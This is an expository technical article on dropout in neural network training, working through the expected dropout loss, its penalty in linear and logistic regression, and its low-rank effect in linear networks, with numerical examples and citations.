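# Dropout as an implicit regulariser: expected-loss analyses and finite training

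## What is dropout, and what does averaging over its noise mean?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of units at every training step. It is meant to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but much worse on new ones. Researchers introduced it in 2012 and still use it in image, speech and language models. In most of the theory about dropout, researchers simplify the analysis by averaging over all the random choices dropout could have made and studying that average instead of the random training run.

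A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers on the training examples. The squared loss for a prediction f and a target y is (y − f)². Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights. That multiple is the learning rate, and the number of steps is the run length. Practitioners usually compute each gradient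 on a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

When the network has enough hidden units and labelled data are scarce, many different settings of the weights fit the training set almost perfectly, and almost all of them do worse on test data, as Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) explained in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Regularisation pushes training towards settings that perform well on new data, commonly by adding a penalty to the loss. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which is half the sum of the squared weights times a strength λ. In linear regression this is called ridge regression, and in neural networks it is mostly called weight decay. Adding this penalty makes explicit what training minimises, whereas dropout only specifies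 what to do at each step, so its effect as a regulariser has to be worked out.

### Masks, and where they came from

At each training step, dropout draws an independent random multiplier mⱼ for every unit j that it may switch off. The multiplier equals 1/q with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. The vector m of these multipliers is the mask, q is the keep probability, and 1 − q is the dropout rate. The step then replaces each such unit's output hⱼ with mⱼhⱼ. A unit with multiplier 0 passes nothing on, and the weights into and out of it get a zero gradient. At test time there is no mask, so every unit is on.

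The factor 1/q gives each multiplier a mean of q · (1/q) + (1 − q) · 0 = 1, so multiplying by it leaves a unit's output unchanged on average. The multiplier's variance is (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.5 the multiplier is 0 or 2 and its variance is 1; at q = 0.8 it is 0 or 1.25 and its variance is 0.25.

Hinton and colleagues instead omitted each hidden unit with probability one half, left the remaining units unscaled, and halved the outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, allowed any keep probability and drew a separate mask for each training example in a batch, so m then stands for all of these masks together. They also noted that one can scale up the remaining units during training and leave the test network unchanged. The two procedures are equivalent only if one rescales the learning rate and initial weights to match, which is easy to forget when studying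 the learning rate itself.

Dropout did well in early tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. Some of the gain may have come from the cap they placed on the size of the weights into each hidden unit. When Srivastava and colleagues later compared regularisers on one architecture, the error was 1.62 per cent with weight decay alone, 1.35 per cent with the cap alone, and 1.05 per cent with dropout and the cap. Dropout brought no improvement with only 100 or 500 training digits, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. The gain grew with more data and then declined.

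Dropout was introduced with two intuitions. One is that it prevents co-adaptation, in which a hidden unit is useful only alongside certain other units. If any unit may be missing at the next step, none can depend on particular others. Srivastava and colleagues compared this to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together. As part of their evidence, they trained two networks, one with dropout and one without, to reconstruct MNIST digits through 256 hidden units. The units trained with dropout responded to edges, strokes and spots, while the others showed no recognisable pattern. Yet the two networks had similar test errors, so this comparison does not by itself link tidier features to better generalisation. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, countered that even where the correct output is simply the sum of the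 inputs, dropout can lead to negative weights, which arguably is co-adaptation. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, disagreed and argued that dropout does prevent co-adaptation.

The other intuition is model averaging. A network with n units that can be on or off contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and each step trains one of them. At test time, the full network is used in place of averaging their predictions. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output (which turns scores into class probabilities), Hinton and colleagues noted that the full network's output exactly matches the average if the average is the geometric mean of the probabilities. In deeper networks the match is approximate, but apparently good. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks per test image to do as well as the single full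 network.

In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) describe both intuitions as still hypothetical and note that recent theory has taken a different approach. That approach averages the losses of the thinned networks, whereas the model-averaging intuition is about averaging their predictions.

### The expected dropout loss and its penalty

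Write L(w) for the ordinary training loss at weights w, and L(w, m) for the loss of the same network under mask m. The expected dropout loss is the average over masks with the weights held fixed:

L̄(w) = E[L(w, m)].

The dropout penalty is what the averaging adds:

R(w) = L̄(w) − L(w).

Helmbold and Long chose the name by analogy with weight decay, where the penalty is likewise the training criterion minus the plain loss. For the squared loss it is easy to see where R comes from. If f(m) is the prediction under mask m, then

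E[(y − f(m))²] = (y − E[f(m)])² + Var[f(m)].

If the masks act only on the last hidden layer and the output is a plain weighted sum, the masked predictions average to the full network's prediction, and R is exactly their variance. R therefore penalises a network whose output varies widely from mask to mask. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues remarked that in regression with linear outputs the full network always has a smaller squared error than the dropout networks have on average, which amounts to saying that R is positive.

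The penalty can be negative when masks act below a non-linear unit, because the masked predictions need not average to the full network's prediction. Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units, all weights equal to 1 and q = 1/2, where dropout acts on the inputs and the hidden units. For the input (1, −1) and target 8, the full network outputs 0, so its loss is 64. Of the sixteen equally likely masks, one gives the output 8, two give 4 and the rest give 0, so the expected dropout loss is 54. The difference of −10 is still called a "penalty", which is a little misleading because it lowers the loss.

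Now take the gradient that a training step really uses, which is the gradient under one drawn mask. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, one can add and subtract terms to get

∇L(w, m) = ∇L(w) + ∇R(w) + ξ(w, m), where ξ(w, m) = ∇L(w, m) − ∇L̄(w).

The term ∇L(w) is the gradient that training without dropout would follow. The term ∇R(w) is the gradient of the penalty, and it is the same for every mask. The remainder ξ is the mask noise, which by construction averages to zero over masks at any fixed w, though its size varies with w. Chizat and colleagues write the same identity in terms of a bias and a centred noise, following *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020). The identity is exact, and becomes an approximation only when one drops ξ.

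### One weight and two masks

Consider a model with a single weight w, a single input equal to 1 and one training example with target 2. Without dropout the prediction is w, the loss is L(w) = (2 − w)², and the best weight is 2. Let dropout act on the input with q = 1/2. The mask is now one number, 2 or 0, with equal chances. Under mask 2 the loss is (2 − 2w)²; under mask 0 the prediction is 0 and the loss is 4, whatever the weight. So

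L̄(w) = ½(2 − 2w)² + ½ · 4 = (2 − w)² + w².

The dropout penalty is w², a ridge penalty, and it moves the best weight from 2 to 1. If a run has reached w = 2, its next gradient splits as follows.

| Mask drawn | Ordinary gradient | Penalty gradient | Mask noise | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

No step uses the averaged gradient of 4. At a learning rate of 0.1, descent on the expected dropout loss would move from 2 to 1.6 in one step, but a real run either moves to 1.2 or stays at 2. After three steps, the averaged version is at about 1.22, while one in eight real runs has drawn mask 0 every time and is still at 2.

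Raising the learning rate to 0.3 has a more drastic effect. Descent on the expected dropout loss then multiplies the distance from w = 1 by −0.2 at every step and converges almost at once. A real run multiplies that distance by −1.4 whenever mask 2 comes up and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so it swings further and further from the minimum. The mean over all possible runs still converges to 1, even though almost every run diverges.

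The example is simpler than usual in one respect, because both masks give a zero gradient at w = 1 and the noise therefore disappears at the minimum. Suppose there is a second input, also equal to 1, with its own weight and its own multiplier. The expected dropout loss now has its minimum where both weights are 2/3. There the gradient for the first weight is 8/3 if both inputs survive, −8/3 if only its own input survives, and 0 if its own input is dropped. These gradients average to zero, but a run with a constant learning rate keeps moving. Unlike with one weight, the same masks in a different order can also lead to different final weights.

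### Why theorists average, and what they give up

L̄ is a deterministic function, so one can differentiate it, look for its minima and compare R with familiar penalties. In some models R has a closed form, and in linear regression it is a version of the ridge penalty. In practice, a closed-form penalty might replace the random masks altogether.

Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, tried such a replacement in Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, by removing the masks and adding deterministic terms to the loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a seven-layer image Transformer with ordinary dropout reached between 85.1 and 85.5 per cent accuracy. With deterministic terms on the feed-forward layers and on the attention values instead, it reached 86.4 per cent, but terms on the attention queries or keys lowered accuracy to about 84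 per cent. The experiment supports the view that deterministic terms can replace dropout. It is weaker evidence that L̄ describes what dropout itself does, because the terms penalise the change that masking would cause in a layer's signals, which is not quite R, and their strengths are adjustable.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained MNIST classifiers with dropout and estimated which ridge penalty with a single strength best accounted for the gradient that remained at the end of training. The fitted penalty explained only a small part of that gradient, and networks retrained with it in place of dropout did not reach dropout's test performance. The true penalty may have a different shape from ridge, or no penalty may capture everything the masks do, and the experiment cannot show which.

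L̄ depends only on the data, the weights and q, so it leaves out the run length, the learning rate and the order of the masks. Helmbold and Long write that their analysis "abstracts away sampling and optimization issues". The usual defence of averaging is that with a small learning rate the weights hardly move over many consecutive steps, so the noise from many masks cancels before it can matter. This is plausible, but it depends on the learning rate and run length, and it needs proof or measurement. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) point out that the well-known link between dropout and L2 penalties in linear regression, now in popular textbooks, concerns the averaged loss and not the weights that gradient descent produces. As late as 2024, *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* described a convergence theory for stochastic gradient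 descent with dropout, without the averaging, as unexplored.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

Researchers use "implicit" and "explicit" for different parts of the gradient. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, computed R for a linear network with one hidden layer and called it an "explicit instantiation of the implicit bias of dropout". Wei and colleagues call the same quantity dropout's explicit regulariser because it changes the expected training objective. They reserve "implicit" for the effect of the mask noise, which they isolated in experiments on language models, and they note the conflict with the 2018 usage in a footnote. Arora and colleagues, including two of the three authors from 2018, had also switched to "explicit" by 2020. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, call both effects "implicit": the penalty, which does not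 depend on the learning rate, and a further term proportional to the learning rate.

Other authors call dropout as a whole "implicit". Rudoler and colleagues list dropout and early stopping among the implicit regularisers, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) classes dropout as implicit because it does not directly modify the loss function. Agrawal and colleagues use "implicit dropout" to mean simply dropout with random masks.

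The disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The penalty is implicit relative to the loss that a programmer writes down, because it doesn't appear there. But it is part of the loss that the updates descend on average, so relative to that baseline only the effect of the noise is implicit. The claim that dropout's implicit regularisation disappears as the learning rate goes to zero is therefore roughly right if "implicit" refers to the effect of the noise, but wrong if it refers to the penalty.

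Here, "dropout penalty" always means R and "mask noise" always means ξ. Dropout as a whole is an implicit regulariser only in the broad sense that its penalty does not appear in the code. In every formula here, q is the probability of keeping a unit. Srivastava and colleagues call this probability p, and Mianjy and colleagues call it θ. Wei and colleagues instead use q for the probability of dropping a unit.

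## What penalty does averaging give in linear and logistic regression?

In linear regression, the dropout penalty is a ridge penalty whose strength on each weight depends on the size of the corresponding feature. In logistic regression, the penalty also depends on how confident the predictions are and can behave very differently from a ridge penalty.

### Linear regression, line by line

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of input features, so it amounts to a network with no hidden layers. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of feature j in training example i, wⱼ the weight of that feature and yᵢ the target. Dropout multiplies each feature value by a random multiplier mᵢⱼ, so the prediction becomes

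fᵢ(m) = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ wⱼ.

Each multiplier has mean 1, so the average prediction is the ordinary one:

E[fᵢ(m)] = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ wⱼ.

The multipliers within an example are independent, and each has variance (1 − q)/q, or 1/q − 1. Variances of independent terms add up, so

Var[fᵢ(m)] = (1/q − 1) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² wⱼ².

The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Summing over all the examples gives

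L̄(w) = L(w) + (1/q − 1) Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ², where sⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ².

Here sⱼ is the squared norm of feature j. The result is exact for every q, and it holds whether each example gets its own mask or all examples share one, because the expected loss is the sum of each example's expected loss.

Srivastava and colleagues derived the same penalty with unscaled masks, then absorbed a factor of q into the weights. They describe the penalty as scaling with each feature's standard deviation, which is right only if the features have mean zero. A feature that always equals 10 has a standard deviation of zero, yet dropout penalises its weight heavily because masking the feature changes the prediction a lot.

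The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the multipliers, so multipliers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/q − 1 would give the same penalty in linear regression. Srivastava and colleagues tried such multipliers in networks with hidden layers, where the argument is no longer exact. The test error was similar to that of ordinary dropout, at 0.95 per cent against 1.08 per cent on MNIST and 12.5 per cent against 12.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

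### How this differs from plain ridge regression

Plain ridge regression adds λ Σⱼ wⱼ², with the same strength λ for every weight. The dropout penalty takes this form when all features have the same squared norm s, with λ = (1/q − 1)s. Dividing each feature by its norm before training always makes this true. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe dropout in linear regression as ridge regression on features normalised this way, and point out that common statistical software normalises them by default.

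Without normalisation, ridge regression depends on the units of measurement. Converting a length from metres to centimetres makes the feature 100 times larger and the weight needed for the same prediction 100 times smaller. The ridge penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 10,000, so the fitted model relies more on that feature. The dropout penalty stays the same, because sⱼ rises by the same factor as wⱼ² falls.

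The penalties also respond differently to more data. If every training example appears twice, L and every sⱼ double, so the minimum of the expected dropout loss stays where it was. A ridge penalty with a fixed λ would be half as large relative to L. When the features are orthogonal, meaning Σᵢ xᵢⱼxᵢₖ = 0 for every pair of different features, the expected dropout loss has its minimum at exactly q times the ordinary least-squares weights, however many examples there are. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, conclude that the estimate then cannot converge to the true weights as data accumulate, unless those weights are zero. With unscaled masks, the minimum for orthogonal features is the least-squares solution itself, and the weights shrink only when they are multiplied by q for testing.

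### Two correlated features

Shrinkage is only part of what happens when features overlap. Write gⱼₖ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼxᵢₖ for the product of two features summed over examples. Setting the gradient of L̄ to zero gives one equation for each weight:

(1/q) sⱼwⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ gⱼₖwₖ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ.

Ordinary least squares has the same equations with 1 in place of 1/q. Dropout increases the product of each feature with itself but does not change the products between different features.

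Take two features with squared norm 1 and correlation 0.8, so that g₁₂ = 0.8. Let the target equal feature 1 exactly, with no label noise, so the true weights are (1, 0). With q = 0.5 the equations are

2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 and 0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8,

and their solution is about (0.405, 0.238). Dropout has more than halved the useful weight and given a substantial weight to a feature that has no effect on the target.

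The reason is that the true weights do badly under masking. They make no errors on the full data, but their dropout penalty is 1, so their expected dropout loss is 1, the same as with both weights at zero. With feature 1 alone, the best weight is 0.5, which gives an expected dropout loss of 0.5. Giving some weight to feature 2 as well lowers the loss to 0.405, because feature 2 can partly compensate when the mask removes feature 1.

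| q | Penalty factor 1/q − 1 | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.792 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.238 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Stronger dropout makes the two weights more alike, and both eventually shrink. Their sum and difference both equal 1 at the true weights, but at q = 0.5 the sum is 0.643 and the difference only 0.167. Because the features mostly rise and fall together, the data constrain the sum much more than the difference, so the penalty shrinks the difference more. Clara and colleagues give a general formula for features of equal norm. Converted to mean-one masks, it multiplies the least-squares solution along each principal direction of the data by σ²/(σ² + (1/q − 1)s), where σ² measures how far the data extend in that direction. Here σ² is 1.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference.

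Because both features have norm 1, ridge regression with λ = 1 would give the same weights as dropout. If feature 2 is multiplied by ten, the two methods no longer agree. Dropout divides w₂ by ten, which leaves every prediction unchanged, but ridge regression moves to about (0.268, 0.058). Its second weight is equivalent to 0.58 per original unit of feature 2, so ridge regression now gives the irrelevant feature more than twice as much weight as the real cause.

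With more features than examples, least squares usually has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. The expected dropout loss still has a single minimum, provided that no feature is zero in every example. Clara and colleagues prove that the predictions at this minimum are always shrunk towards zero and never fit the data exactly.

### From input noise to logistic regression

Before dropout, Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs during training acts as a penalty. Bishop expanded the squared loss in powers of the noise and averaged over the noise. To leading order, the noise adds a penalty equal to its variance times the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. The expansion also contains a term with second derivatives that can be negative, but Bishop showed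 that this term vanishes at the minimum, to the same order, if the network is flexible enough to output the average target for each input.

In a linear model the slope with respect to feature j is wⱼ, so additive noise gives plain ridge regression. Dropout noise is proportional to the value of the feature it disturbs, which produces the factor sⱼ.

Wager and colleagues used the same kind of expansion for dropout in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label y, coded as 1 or 0. It computes a score z = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ and turns it into a probability π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that y is 1. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. In every model of this family the loss has the form

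A(z) − yz,

up to a constant, where A is a convex function. In logistic regression A(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), and in linear regression A(z) = z²/2, which makes the loss half the squared error.

Masking leaves the mean of z unchanged, so the term yz drops out of the penalty. What remains is

R(w) = Σᵢ (E[A(zᵢ(m))] − A(zᵢ)),

where zᵢ(m) is the score under mask m. R cannot be negative, because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. It also contains no labels, so one can estimate it partly from unlabelled examples. Wager and colleagues did so on a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 87.78 to 89.52 per cent with single words as features, and from 91.31 to 91.98 per cent with word pairs added. It didn't always help: on one of six datasets in a separate comparison, the unlabelled examples lowered accuracy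 from 81.23 to 80.33 per cent.

In logistic regression, computing R exactly means averaging over every combination of dropped features. Wager and colleagues therefore expanded A to second order around the unmasked score. The first-order term averages to zero, leaving

R(w) ≈ ½ (1/q − 1) Σᵢ A″(zᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ².

For linear regression A″ = 1, and the formula is exact. For logistic regression A″ = π(1 − π), which depends on the predicted probability. It is 0.25 at π = 0.5, about 0.05 at π = 0.95 and about 0.01 at π = 0.99. The logistic loss is strongly curved near z = 0 and almost straight far from it. On a straight stretch, the changes in loss from upward and downward changes in the score cancel, so masking does not change the average loss. The approximation therefore gives a smaller penalty for confident predictions. Bishop's cross-entropy formula gives the same factor π(1 − π) for a logistic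 output under additive noise.

### Fisher information and rare features

Collecting the terms for each weight turns the approximation into

R(w) ≈ ½ (1/q − 1) Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ², where cⱼ = Σᵢ A″(zᵢ)xᵢⱼ².

The number cⱼ is the curvature of the ordinary loss with respect to wⱼ alone. At the best weights for unlimited data, cⱼ divided by the number of examples estimates a diagonal entry of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information the data provide about each weight. Dropout is therefore approximately L2 regularisation after rescaling each feature by the square root of its Fisher information. Wager and colleagues call the regularisation "adaptive" because the cⱼ depend on the predictions and so change during training, unlike the sⱼ of linear regression.

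This matters most for rare features, such as unusual words in a document. An example in which feature j is zero adds nothing to cⱼ. A large weight on a rare word therefore adds little to the penalty if the model makes a confident prediction whenever the word appears. In ridge regression, the penalty on a weight depends only on its size.

To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated data designed to bring out dropout's advantage, with 50 informative features, each active in 4 per cent of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. They gave all features the same expected squared size, so that normalisation alone could not explain a difference. With 75 training examples and well-chosen settings for both methods, dropout reached 73 per cent accuracy on test examples that contained a signal, against 66 per cent for L2. Over all test examples, most of which contained no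 signal, dropout reached 55 per cent and L2 53 per cent.

Results were similar on real text, where dropout beat L2-regularised logistic regression on all six of Wager and colleagues' document datasets, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. In these experiments they minimised the quadratic approximation directly and drew no masks. The results therefore show that the penalty is a good regulariser for text. They are only indirect evidence that it describes training with random masks, although Wager and colleagues report similar results from the two methods.

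### Where the approximation fails

A second-order expansion is accurate when the noise is small, but at q = 0.5 dropout either zeroes or doubles every feature. In the simplest case, one example with a single active feature and score z, the exact penalty is ½A(2z) + ½A(0) − A(z), which we can compare with the approximation.

| Score z | Predicted probability | Approximate penalty | Exact penalty |
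|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.329 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.011 | 0.346 |

The approximation works well for uncertain predictions but is badly wrong for confident ones, where it falls towards zero while the exact penalty keeps rising and then levels off. Wager and colleagues reported that their formula tends to overestimate the penalty slightly near π = 0.5 and to underestimate it for very confident predictions. On a text task with 22,000 features, the formula tracked the exact penalty for most of training and became less accurate only as the model grew highly confident.

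Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, proved that if only one weight is non-zero, the exact penalty per example never exceeds (1 − q) ln 2 times the fraction of examples in which the feature is active, however large the weight. At q = 0.5 that limit is 0.347 for a feature that is always active. A ridge penalty has no such limit. The bound is also proportional to the dropout rate, 1 − q, whereas the approximation goes to infinity as q goes to zero.

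With a single feature, the exact dropout penalty grows with confidence and then levels off, so dropout does not penalise confident predictions less. It can do so when several features support the same prediction. If k active features all push the score the same way and their weights become very large, the penalty for that example approaches (1 − q)ᵏ ln 2, because the prediction is uncertain only when the mask drops all of them. With ten such features and q = 0.5, this is less than 0.001. Documents contain many words, which may be why the approximation worked so well on text.

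### Not monotonic and not convex

Any ridge penalty grows as a weight moves away from zero. The exact logistic penalty need not. Consider one example with both features equal to 1, q = 0.5 and w₂ fixed at 2:

| w₁ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dropout penalty | 0.663 | 0.428 | 0.229 | 0.162 | 0.164 |

Raising w₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty because both features then push the score in the same direction. Lowering w₁ from 0 to −1 nearly doubles the penalty because the features then push in opposite directions and dropping either one changes the score sharply. Helmbold and Long proved that the penalty initially falls as w₁ rises from 0 for any positive w₂ and any positive feature values. They also proved that if two weighted features have opposite signs in some example, scaling up both weights together makes the penalty grow without bound.

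Together, these facts imply that the penalty is not convex. A convex function's value at the midpoint between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. In the same example, the penalty is about 0.35 at weights (20, 0) and (0, −20), but 4.65 at their midpoint, (10, −10). Helmbold and Long also show that no convex function approximates the penalty to within any constant factor.

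The expected dropout loss L̄ is nevertheless convex, because it averages losses that are each convex in the weights. R is the difference between L̄ and L, and a difference of two convex functions can have almost any shape, though in linear regression R is also convex.

The infinite penalties matter less than they seem to, because setting all weights to zero gives an expected dropout loss L̄ of ln 2 (about 0.693) per example, and any weights with a larger penalty per example are already worse than that. The finite penalties can leave L̄ without a minimum at any finite weights. If a feature points towards the correct label whenever it is active, increasing its weight always lowers L̄. Words that appear in only one training document are features of this kind, and they are common in text datasets. On such data, the final weights must therefore depend on when training stops. An L2 penalty of any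 strength would give a minimum at finite weights.

### When L2 and dropout choose different classifiers

These differences can change which classifier is learned. Helmbold and Long constructed a dataset with three equally common examples, (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1), all labelled "yes". Equal positive weights classify all three correctly, and weak enough L2 regularisation finds weights that do so. The minimum of the expected dropout loss misclassifies a third of the data whenever q is 2/3 or less. When the mask removes feature 1, two of the three examples push the weight of feature 2 down, and the third example is not enough to offset this.

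In another of Helmbold and Long's datasets, a correct classifier needs a weight on feature 1 more than ten times as large as the weight on feature 2. Dropout allows one large weight and classifies everything correctly for any q of at least 1/2, whereas L2 regularisation with λ between 0.01 and 1 misclassifies at least a seventh of the data. A much weaker L2 penalty would also work, because a straight line separates the two classes. But Helmbold and Long used the same settings on both datasets, so one method being stronger overall cannot explain why each does better on one of them.

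Penalising opposed weights causes errors on a further dataset. Most of its examples are either (10, 9) labelled "yes" or (9, 10) labelled "no", so the useful signal is the difference between the features. L2 regularisation finds weights of about (2.8, −2.75). Dropout with q = 0.5 gives about (0.035, 0.014), so it misclassifies every (9, 10) example, or 32 per cent of the data. Helmbold and Long take this as evidence that dropout discourages co-adaptation, since each of the L2 weights would be harmful without the other, but this task needed co-adaptation.

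The claim that dropout is L2 regularisation is therefore true of the expected loss in linear regression, provided the penalty accounts for the size of each feature, but false in general. Rudoler and colleagues tried and failed to replace dropout with a fitted ridge penalty, which fits this conclusion but gives it only limited support. In ten MNIST networks with three hidden layers and q = 0.7, median test accuracy was 98.345 per cent with dropout, 97.85 per cent with the fitted ridge penalty and 97.86 per cent with neither. However, the fitted penalty strengths were only around 10⁻⁹, too weak to have much effect. Rudoler and colleagues fitted them once the networks classified every training example correctly, and did not tune them. A stronger ridge penalty might have come closer to dropout.

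## What penalty does averaging give in networks with hidden layers?

With the squared loss, dropout on the last hidden layer gives the same penalty as in linear regression, with hidden units in place of features. Unlike those features, the hidden units change during training. In linear networks with several outputs, this makes dropout favour low-rank solutions, which a ridge penalty does not do. For masks on earlier layers of a non-linear network, the penalty can generally only be approximated.

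### Hidden units as features

Let hⱼ(x) be the output of hidden unit j for input x, and let the vector uⱼ hold the weights from that unit to each of the network's outputs. With masks on the r hidden units, the prediction is Σⱼ mⱼhⱼ(x)uⱼ. If L is the squared error summed over outputs and averaged over examples, the variance argument for linear regression gives

R = κ Σⱼ aⱼ²‖uⱼ‖², where κ = 1/q − 1.

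Here κ is the variance of one multiplier and aⱼ² is the mean of hⱼ(x)² over the training examples. The formula is exact for any activation function and any number of layers below, as long as those layers have no masks.

Now suppose the hidden units are linear, so that hⱼ(x) = vⱼ·x, where vⱼ holds the unit's incoming weights. The network multiplies the input by the matrix M = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼᵀ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, then aⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖ and

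R = κ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖².

Mianjy and colleagues point out that this penalty is κ times the squared path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and sums the products. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's predictions and the path norm unchanged, but changes an ordinary L2 penalty.

### One matrix, two factorisations

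The loss without dropout depends only on M, but many choices of hidden units produce the same M, and their penalties differ. A network that minimises the expected dropout loss must therefore have the smallest penalty among networks that compute the same M.

The matrix M = diag(3, 1) multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1. A network with two hidden units can compute M by giving each input its own unit, with u₁ = v₁ = (√3, 0) and u₂ = v₂ = (0, 1). With q = 0.5, κ = 1 and the penalty is 3² + 1² = 10. Another solution has u₁ = v₁ = (√3, 1)/√2 and u₂ = v₂ = (√3, −1)/√2. The products u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ still add up to M, but every vector now has a squared norm of 2, so the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8.

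No other choice does better. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, here 3 and 1, and the nuclear norm ‖M‖∗ is their sum, here 4. Write bⱼ = ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖ for the strength of unit j. Two inequalities give the lower bound:

- Σⱼ bⱼ² ≥ (Σⱼ bⱼ)²/r, with equality only when all the bⱼ are the same.
- Σⱼ bⱼ ≥ ‖M‖∗, because each uⱼvⱼᵀ has nuclear norm bⱼ and the nuclear norm of a sum is at most the sum of the nuclear norms.

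Together they give

R ≥ (κ/r)‖M‖∗²,

which is 4²/2 = 8 in the example. Mianjy and colleagues call a network equalised when all its hidden units have the same strength. They prove that every matrix a linear network with one hidden layer can compute has an equalised factorisation that reaches this bound, and that every global minimum of the expected dropout loss is equalised. Their construction starts from the singular-value factorisation and rotates the hidden units until their strengths match, as in the example.

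### Why the solution has low rank

If the true relationship is y = M₀x without noise, minimising the expected dropout loss now amounts to choosing the matrix M that minimises

‖M₀ − M‖² + (κ/r)‖M‖∗²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The solution subtracts the same amount from every singular value of M₀ and sets to zero any that would become negative. By contrast, dropout on the inputs of a model without a hidden layer multiplies every singular value by q when the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1. For M₀ = diag(3, 1) and two hidden units, the fitted singular values are:

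| q | Dropout on hidden units | Dropout on inputs, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 and 0.8 | 2.7 and 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 and 0.6 | 2.4 and 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.2 |

At q = 0.5, hidden-unit dropout removes the weaker direction entirely. Removing it helps if the weak directions are mostly noise, but hurts if they carry signal, as they do here.

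The effect requires more than one output. With a single output, M has only one singular value, and dropout on the hidden units just scales the least-squares weights by 1/(1 + κ/r). In the earlier example with two correlated features and true weights (1, 0), dropout on the inputs moved some weight to the irrelevant feature. In a linear network with one hidden unit and q = 0.5, dropout on that unit would give (0.5, 0) instead. Arora and colleagues conclude that such uniform scaling does not seem useful.

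### Width weakens the penalty

Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, had already derived the same penalty for approximating a given matrix by a product of two factors, where dropout removes matching columns of the factors. They noticed a problem that arises when the number of columns is not fixed. Duplicating every column and dividing all entries by √2 leaves the product unchanged but halves the penalty, so repeating this can make the penalty as small as one likes.

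They propose lowering q as the factorisation grows, so that κ/r stays constant. With 100 columns, q would have to be about 0.083 to match the penalty's strength for a single column at q = 0.9, so dropout would remove about 92 columns at each step. In a test on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10 with added noise, a fixed q of 0.9 hardly changed the small singular values, whereas the adapted q recovered the correct rank. Mianjy and colleagues object that practitioners do not adapt q this way, and their results hold for any fixed q and any fixed width. The two accounts are compatible, because a fixed q does give a squared nuclear norm penalty whose strength falls as 1/r.

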